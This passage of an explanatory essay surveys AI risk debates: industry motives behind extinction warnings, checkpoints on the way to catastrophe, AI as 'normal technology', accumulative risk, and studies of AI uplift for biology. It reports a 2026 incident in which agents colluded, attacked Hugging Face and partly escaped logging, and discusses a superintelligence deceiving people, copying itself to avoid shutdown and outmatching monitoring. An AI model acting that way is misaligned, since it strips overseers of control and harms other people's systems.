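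Gebru and Bender have pressed this argument since the summer of 2026. Bender said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which an all-powerful machine is about to arrive and everyone had better buy it soon. In her interview with Duran, Gebru linked the warnings to OpenAI and Anthropic's planned stock market listings and to the defence contracts they wanted. Thomas Dekeyser, of the University of Southampton, said in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that the idea of an existential threat helps companies that need immense investment, and that these companies would rather regulate themselves than have governments do it.

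Müller and Spielkamp explain why companies are so comfortable discussing superintelligence. Profits continue if it stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so a company loses nothing by discussing it. A rule against manipulating users, however, could cost the company money next year.

The flattery is easy to see. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes how the news media treated industry insiders as the authorities after a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning in September 2026. Bender complained at the time about how journalists decided who counted as an expert. Jecker's summary cites a Stanford analysis in which authors with industry ties produced 71 per cent more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022.

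There is less evidence that the flattery has influenced the law. Müller and Spielkamp point to the US Senate, where a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the chamber's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not that it changed any rule, and the foundation is not an AI developer. El Louadi asserts that the dominant firms gain immunity from competition and privacy law by posing as guardians of safety, but gives no data.

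Some evidence points the other way. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also note that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Warnings can also lead to demands that no developer would choose. When Meta's head of AI said that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

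Even if every warning benefited the person who made it, the warnings could still be true. People can also benefit from denying the risk. Exame reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero, while defending the open models that his company distributes. A Google vice president co-wrote the Noema essay. Neither man's position at his company shows that he is wrong.

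The same motive can also be used to explain opposite outcomes. Gebru told Duran that AI companies had raised the alarm ahead of their listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Both claims may be true, but if a listing and a delay each confirm the theory, neither can test it. McCrosky is more careful. He thinks that most people with these fears are sincere, and that their conclusion, to spend charitable money on building AI properly, happens to be what they wanted to do anyway.

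The argument gives good reason to discount a company's claims about its own product and to look for evidence from people without a stake. It is also useful for reading particular bills. Richards and colleagues warn, for example, that limits on open release could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. A legislator who supports such limits for safety reasons should still ask which companies would gain from them.

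### Institutions for a later danger

Müller and Spielkamp say that today's decisions should leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". An authority that supervised hiring software would need power to demand records, auditors who could test a model, a system for reporting incidents, and courts used to holding developers responsible. All of these would help against a more dangerous system. The authors also describe how neglecting present harms could lead to disaster: violations of rights weaken democracies, which then fail to coordinate and so cannot deal with an existential threat. They suspect that longtermists, who give the far future priority over the present, pay too little attention to dangers with such complicated causes. They concede that empirical research is needed to show how common that bias is and what effects it has.

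The summer's incidents lend this argument some support. Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months before the attack on Hugging Face and failed to act on them. She attributes the danger to inadequate safeguards. An outside inspector with access to the company's records could have asked why nobody had responded, without relying on a theory of superintelligence.

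But negligence and dangerous technology make each other worse. Carelessness that might only embarrass a company with a weak model can damage other people's computers when the model is strong. So Olson's account is a reason both to regulate companies and to care how capable their systems become.

It is also uncertain how much of an institution's skill would carry over. Powers to inspect and penalise would be useful in almost any case. But a statistician who can find bias in hiring data cannot, without other training, judge whether a model would help someone alter a virus, and some of that work must be done in secret, unlike a public appeals process. Swoboda and colleagues argue that we may have to study scenarios in which AI takes control to learn which human failings matter most. They are answering the claim that, because AI disasters come from human failings, we can prevent them by correcting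 those failings and have little need to study such scenarios. If Casper is right that open-weight models will soon match the best closed ones at hacking, a new regulator may also be set up too late to prepare for that danger.

### Checkpoints on the way to a catastrophe

Those who give extinction risk lower priority need a reason to think they can safely wait to address it. Richards and colleagues offer one, which is that a catastrophe would require many steps and people could intervene at each of these checkpoints.

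They start from three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for its resources, hunting it, and changing its climate or habitat. AI can't yet do any of these by itself. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would have an interest in keeping them alive until someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres. It could kill on a mass scale if it controlled weapons, but a government would first have to give it that control. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. Each of these steps would be large and visible, and robots are improving more slowly than software. An AI might persuade people to take the steps for it, so the authors recommend preparing as people do against email fraud, with training and protective software. If society started to take these steps, the risk could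 become a higher priority.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that checkpoints exist but doubt that people would use them well. They consider the checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence weak, because such a system could earn money, deceive people, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument depends on strong assumptions about what a superintelligence could do, and Richards and colleagues doubt that the concept of superintelligence is even well defined. The argument about earlier checkpoints does not depend on those assumptions. To stop in time, developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and their competitors would have to stop too. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

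Fast or hidden steps make this worse. If society had five chances to stop a disaster and missed each one 20 per cent of the time, independently, it would miss all five about once in 3,000 cases. If three steps happened too quickly or out of sight, society would have only two chances and would miss both one time in 25. The misses may not be independent either, since a company that ignores the first warning because of its competitors will feel the same pressure at the second.

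The attack on Hugging Face fits both sides of this dispute. People discovered and stopped it, and the agents never came close to controlling an economy. Yet according to Exame, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate found a way to exchange messages, about 700 joined the attack, and the records missed part of what they did. OpenAI had passed an earlier checkpoint without acting, according to Olson. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) cites a warning from the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra that future swarms of agents could hide their tracks better.

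The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe are also specific to an AI that acts against humanity on its own. A person who wants to release a pathogen doesn't need automated mines or robot factories. Other measures could stop that person, such as a refused DNA order, a closed account or a police investigation.

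## Views that reject the choice between the two

A supplier that refuses a DNA order can stop an attacker whether or not a chatbot helped plan the attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most protection against the misuse of AI should work this way. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and defended it in a second essay for the institute in May 2026. Other writers reject the choice between present harms and catastrophe for different reasons. Some think present harms could add up to a catastrophe, and others think one field should deal with both.

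### Slow economic change and fast misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed most of economic life while remaining tools that people control. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, organisations have to adopt it, and people have to change how they work. Electricity brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

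Concern for safety slows adoption further. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Counting users can also overstate how much people use AI. About 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

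None of this protects against an attacker, who can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan say in the 2026 essay. Their view of misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. They think giving defenders powerful AI often tips this balance in the defenders' favour. For example, a company can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software before anyone exploits them, and it has better access to that software than an outsider does.

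Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the other. Low unemployment, for example, does not show that terrorists will find AI useless. The two claims are also in tension, because defences have to spread through organisations at the slow speed Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while attacks do not. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. In places like these, a capability that favours defenders in the long run could still favour attackers for years.

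### Resilience or nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* means reducing risk by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, for example by licensing powerful models or banning open-weight ones. *Resilience* is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience.

Some who reject the choice argue that it is difficult to make a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user advertising a product from one trying to steal a password. If the developer makes it refuse, honest users lose a useful tool, and if not, the thief gets the email. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training act later, when the attack reaches its target, and they also stop frauds that people write themselves.

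Limits on access are also hard to maintain. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the core methods are public and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Controls would have to become stricter as training became cheaper. If society relied on them and neglected other defences, a leaked model or a cheaper training method could leave it unprotected.

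They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. How much it helps depends on what defenders do with the extra time. If open models trail by about six months, as Casper estimates, that is plenty of time for a software company that can repair its flaws in six weeks but of little use to a hospital that needs three years.

They object most strongly to what they call extraordinary interventions, which they identify by three marks. Such an intervention is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product someone else might misuse. And it bypasses normal governance, as when a president acts by emergency order. A measure need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order banning open-weight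 models before anyone had used one in an attack would have all three marks.

These criteria do not neatly separate resilience from nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening of DNA orders, but a law requiring it would burden companies because of what their customers might do, as nonproliferation measures do. They also accept that precaution is not always a fault, so the test is most useful for judging how good the reasons for a measure are.

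Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 essay that defences against existing bioterrorism will also be effective when the terrorists use AI. This may be true of each attempt, but more attacks could still succeed if AI increases the number of attempts. If safeguards stop 95 per cent of 20 attempts, one gets through. If AI raised the number to 200, ten would get through, and the safeguards would have to stop 99.5 per cent to bring that back to one. So even someone who prefers resilience needs to know how much AI adds to the threat.

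Much of what they recommend should be acceptable to people who fear superintelligence. It includes protecting the free press, bringing more technical expertise into government, and setting up early warning systems and incident reporting. The conflict is over making powerful AI widely available through competition and open models. This would spread the means of defence and prevent monopolies if AI remains a tool, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would not undo earlier releases.

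Resilience also requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work and that its record on resilience so far is underwhelming. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because the president can impose them alone. Their case for resilience is therefore stronger as an account of what a competent government should do than as a prediction of what the present one will do.

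### Two replies

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the economic argument. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he also contrasts AI with cars, which "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", and takes seriously the possibility that AI, unlike earlier technologies, will learn to build better versions of itself.

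Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their second essay in reply to Thompson. By their account, he thinks AI's risks are abnormal because new abilities emerge that even developers don't know about, so he supports stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They object that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants or where these would end. The objection is fair, but it doesn't answer his point about unexpected abilities. General preparation helps with some surprises, as a good public health system does against a pathogen nobody predicted. It helps less when a new ability exposes a weakness that defenders didn't know they had.

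The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to the 2025 essay and rejects the economic argument too. The project is a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. The group says that the boldest adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without their institutions' involvement, even if hospitals are slow to buy prediction software. Its forecast also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument for slow adoption does not cover the armed forces.

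The two sides also disagree about control. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar defences are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but it says that relying on them to stop a hostile superintelligence would be like relying on ordinary computer security to stop a state intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. If they are right, the comparison does not hold, but their defences could fail too if AI becomes far more capable than people working with it.

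Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They think more observation would settle much less about the risk of nuclear war.

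The AI Futures Project replies that unknown facts, such as whether a leader plans an invasion, could be decisive for nuclear war as well, so the difference is one of degree. It also points out that in early March 2020 some people thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about. That one case doesn't show that such worries are usually right, and the group itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. But it is right that uncertainty about whether a risk exists is no reason to act as if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss such risks either, since they want governments to pay for research on them.

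The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence on this dispute. The 2025 essay says that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, and that a system that misinterpreted commands would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it in more important ones. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model, which counts against the first claim. The attack fits the second claim better, because OpenAI discovered the problem in testing, although the test harmed another company.

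### Smaller harms that end in collapse

Narayanan and Kapoor do rank harms. They write that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, loss of trust and similar harms become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. They think these harms are very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such harms could threaten it.

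Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways to reach an existential catastrophe. In a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, leads to it directly. In an *accumulative* one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the second to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his fears were different from Timnit Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In Kasirzadeh's account, the harms Gebru describes could help cause the outcome Hinton fears.

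Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI trading systems have made markets unstable, and years of deepfakes have destroyed people's trust in what they see and hear. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause the markets to crash, and the crash leads to riots. Governments struggle to restore order because people are already divided and distrustful. Meanwhile, errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help with a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

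An attack on three continents would be a disaster in any society, and could by itself meet the state laws' thresholds for catastrophe. So the argument depends on the earlier harms being the reason the world fails to recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since societies went on functioning through the pandemic.

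A simple calculation shows how gradual erosion could matter. Suppose each failure causes, on average, *r* further failures. If *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.5, the total is two failures. At 0.8 it is five, and at 0.95 it is 20. At 1 or above, the calculated total grows without limit. The same small loss of resilience therefore does little damage when society is robust and a great deal when it is near the threshold. But nobody has measured *r* for a whole society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to identify thresholds and warning signs and to check their models against data.

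To confirm her chain of events, they would need evidence for each link. They would first have to show that AI caused the erosion of trust, for instance by finding that trust fell further where more AI-generated falsehoods circulated, after allowing for other causes. They could then compare similar blackouts in different places. If the chain is right, order should return more slowly where trust is lower, and low trust and unstable markets together should delay recovery by more than the sum of their separate delays. If recovery from small shocks slowed over the years, that would be a warning sign. If places with heavy AI use recovered just as fast as others, the chain would look weak. Strong evidence for every link would show that society was becoming more fragile, but it would not show that a collapse would be irreversible.

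Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh for modelling only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice harm, organise against it and change the rules. After automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. In the calculation above, a measure like this lowers *r*. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but her example contains little effective opposition. Jedlička also expects major conflict over AI, so he does not assume that society's reactions will always help. Testing the accumulative view therefore requires measuring both how fast problems grow and how fast people correct them.

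Other gradual scenarios involve no attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of their roles. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI displaces so many workers that people cannot afford to survive. It concludes that this risk is hard to manage at its source because most people want capable AI. Much of the work must therefore go into how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met, which again points to resilience. Thompson's employment figures show no sign of displacement on that scale yet.

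### One definition of safety

If small harms can grow into large ones, it may make little sense to study them in separate fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. This definition covers harms from a biased hiring model as well as large-scale terrorism. They reject the habit of reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems. They also reject treating safety as a branch of engineering, because that would exclude useful work in philosophy and law.

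One reason for rejecting the choice is that near-term and catastrophic harms often have a common cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of what was in its training data. Techniques for examining a model's internal workings may help with either problem. Some catastrophes would also be larger versions of familiar harms, as when manipulation of voters grows into the permanent loss of democracy. Work on the two kinds of harm still requires partly different skills.

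Their other reason is practical. They argue that the field would do better if it chose projects by how much harm each was likely to prevent than if it automatically put catastrophe first. They want research on both kinds of harm to appear at the same conferences, politicians to consult experts on both, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that their definition settles who belongs to the field but not what the field should do first. Work on catastrophic harms would still come first under the definition if it would prevent more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it would not prevent more harm, but this does not follow from their definition.

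Their practical argument also assumes that the field can judge projects accurately. They point out that work on existing systems is easier to assess, so a committee comparing all proposals might favour those with measurable results, even if a less certain project would prevent more harm. Funders who accept the shared definition could therefore still set aside money for one kind of risk. One might do so for catastrophic risks, to correct for the committee's preference. Another might do so for present harms, fearing that proposals based on speculative estimates of enormous losses would otherwise win every comparison.

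Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, take a broad view of safety but still rank the risks. They count damage to people's working lives as a safety problem and argue that it may be the greatest immediate risk. Their evidence includes a study that found a 21 per cent fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared.

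## Whether AI removes the obstacles to biological weapons

Amodei fears misuse in biology more than in any other field, and his argument depends on AI getting people past obstacles that have stopped nearly everyone so far. Since 2025, researchers have tested directly whether it can, by giving beginners a chatbot and seeing how far they get. Other evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what their users ask for, and from biologists who have built AI-designed viruses.

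### The obstacles

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs to know what to make and how, and also needs materials, laboratory skill, and a way to produce the weapon in quantity and deliver it. A chatbot can supply the knowledge most easily. It can't supply materials, and some companies that make DNA check what their customers order. Laboratory skill is a harder case because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. An experienced technician can see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy, while a beginner with perfect instructions may not notice.

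For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and listed nine reasons why biological weapons are rare. She found that the weapons are difficult to make, and that AI may not change this in the near term as much as people think. Researchers at the Belfer Center agree that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff is still a barrier, but they think this barrier is weakening and that AI can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

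Aum Shinrikyo had resources and was determined to kill, but it failed at production in its biological programme and at delivery in its sarin attack. Transformer suggests that today's AI systems, which are already good at some kinds of logistics, might have helped with the delivery. Hailey Wingo, of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, thinks such logistical help could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon.

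One cult is a small sample, and the wider record is hard to interpret. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented and how many the plotters abandoned as too difficult. The Greek news site Enikos reports his remarks in a summary of a New York Times analysis. AI that made the work easier could matter a great deal if most plotters gave up because it was too hard, but it would matter less if hardly anyone tried.

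### A trial in a working laboratory

In early 2025 AI models began to outscore biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then set out to learn whether such a model would help a beginner do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot.)

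The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

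The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They received no instructions beyond safety training and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three of the central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

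Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going, even when they did not finish.

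Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show a process instead of just describing it. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

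### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so a few individuals could change the result. Four more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 10.4 per cent, more than one and a half times the other group's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

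Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. So few participants succeeded that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

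The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval (the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, under the model) was 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent. They devised this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little data, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

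Still, the upper end of that range makes a very large effect, such as a tenfold one, improbable for beginners like these using models from mid-2025. Amodei reported a possible doubling or tripling from Anthropic's own measurements. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic measured different tasks.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish describing laboratory work from being able to do it, and call the second "real uplift". They compared two groups of employees with no laboratory experience. One group had only the internet, and the other also had an OpenAI model. There were some signs that AI helped, but with ten participants in total, no effect of ordinary size could have reached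 statistical significance.

Neither experiment shows that beginners could make a virus by themselves from start to finish. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and let people do them separately. Someone working alone and in secret would first have to obtain a laboratory and materials, but might have longer than eight weeks.

### Why AI helped so much more on a computer

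The other large study of 2026 had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer ("in silico"). Ten participants without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with AI for some and without it for others. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Overall, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

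The beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. Some participants had also tested AI models before, and a few found questions from two of the sets online. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to base this debate on evidence, and suggests reading them together. They measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. An AI model can answer a question without human help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so a participant could have done better by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, a person still has to act on the answer, notice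 when something has gone wrong and work out why.

The time available may also have mattered. Someone with a few hours to answer a hard question has little chance of learning the subject from the internet, while someone with eight weeks, free use of a laboratory and unlimited attempts can watch videos, fail and try again. If the internet group at Active Site learned most of what it needed this way, AI could give much better answers and still add little to the number of people who finished.

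Beginners using AI can still struggle with the planning as well as the lab work. At Active Site, the models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, which requires a good deal of planning on a computer before any lab work. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. An expert would discard a wrong answer at once, but a beginner who can't recognise it may lose days to it.

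The results from Zhang and colleagues support their conclusion that more and more people could get enough rare knowledge to attempt something harmful. Nearly 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The trial at Active Site is the better guide to what happens once people have that information, and it suggests that in mid-2025 AI had weakened the obstacle of knowledge much more than the obstacle of laboratory skill.

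### Newer models and more skilled users

Developers have released several generations of models since then, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their data suggest that a model that made fewer planning mistakes would address one of the problems their participants had, and a model that watched through a camera and corrected the user's technique would address another.

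Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will learn to exploit AI first, so by the time it clearly helps beginners, it will already have helped more dangerous people for a while. This seems right but incomplete. Experts can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, but they also need less help, and there are far fewer of them than beginners. That difference matters if Amodei is right that the danger comes from the number of people AI could help.

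According to *Bio hazards*, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London is particularly concerned about people with intermediate expertise. The team at Active Site wants to study "AI power users", who are unusually good at getting the most from a model. *Bio hazards* also identifies two larger gaps in the public evidence. No published experiment has tested whether AI helps people make disease-causing viruses or bacteria, which may behave differently from harmless ones, or whether it helps with sustained production. Governments would probably need to take part in filling these gaps, because the experiments would be dangerous.

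Even a good measurement of uplift would not translate directly into a probability of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is reasonable that the risk of an outbreak would rise less than beginners' chance of success. Most outbreaks that people might cause would not depend on a beginner with a chatbot, and an attacker who succeeds in the laboratory can still fail at other stages, as in the earlier example of an attack in five stages.

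### Tools that design biology

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, to predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes. It can find patterns that no one has described, whereas chatbots learn mainly from text and so mostly repeat and combine what people have written. The best-known design tool is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Transformer notes that before 2020, working out one protein's shape took months or years and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold has now predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

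These tools have made some kinds of design much more reliable. A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, writing in War on the Rocks, gives the example of proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. At the earlier rate, a small team could achieve little in a year because it would spend nearly all its time testing designs that failed.

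The most striking results concern viruses. Scientists used AI to design the genome of a virus that infects bacteria, and then built the virus. This work dates to September 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on such risks. News reports in August 2026 again described AI-designed viruses unknown in nature. In the experiment Enikos describes, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute took Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of millions of species, and trained it further on one family of viruses that infect only bacteria. It generated hundreds of thousands of new genomes, and 16 of them became working viruses.

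The team built only a small selection of the designs, so the low number of successes does not mean that nearly all the designs were useless. War on the Rocks reports that about 5 per cent were viable, which fits 16 successes if the researchers built roughly 300. All the successful designs were at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus. The model was producing variations on existing viruses, from a large family that it had learned from.

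Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that the developers of Evo 2 also left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This makes the tool less useful for designing dangerous viruses, but the protection ends if someone with suitable data and enough skill trains a similar model without the restriction. Transformer reports that most biological design tools are open-source and have no safeguards. They also cost far less to build than the leading chatbots, so the researcher in War on the Rocks doubts that slowing down the largest AI companies would do much to slow the development of these tools. Viruses that attack bacteria also have good uses, such as treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

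For now, a design tool is of little use to a beginner. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein she half remembered in AlphaFold's database and could make little sense of what she found. A design also has to be made into a living virus, and the researcher in War on the Rocks says that every conceivable route to releasing an AI-designed virus still requires a skilled technician. He expects automated laboratories to become more common only in the 2030s. But he adds that tens of thousands of people have such skills, which makes this more of a barrier to isolated amateurs than to governments or well-staffed groups.

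Chatbots may soon make the tools easier to use. Richard Moulange, also of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Transformer that he expects scientists to ask an AI agent their questions, and the agent to run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, warns that the combination may have abilities that do not show up when developers test each part separately. Agents that run the tools would partly undo the reassurance that chatbots cannot design viruses and that only specialists can use the tools that do. This is still a prospect, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or obtained materials for one.

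### What Anthropic says about its own models

AI companies test their models for biological risks before release, and their findings are the main public evidence about models from 2026. The companies choose the tests, grade them and decide how much to publish, so outsiders can rarely check the results.

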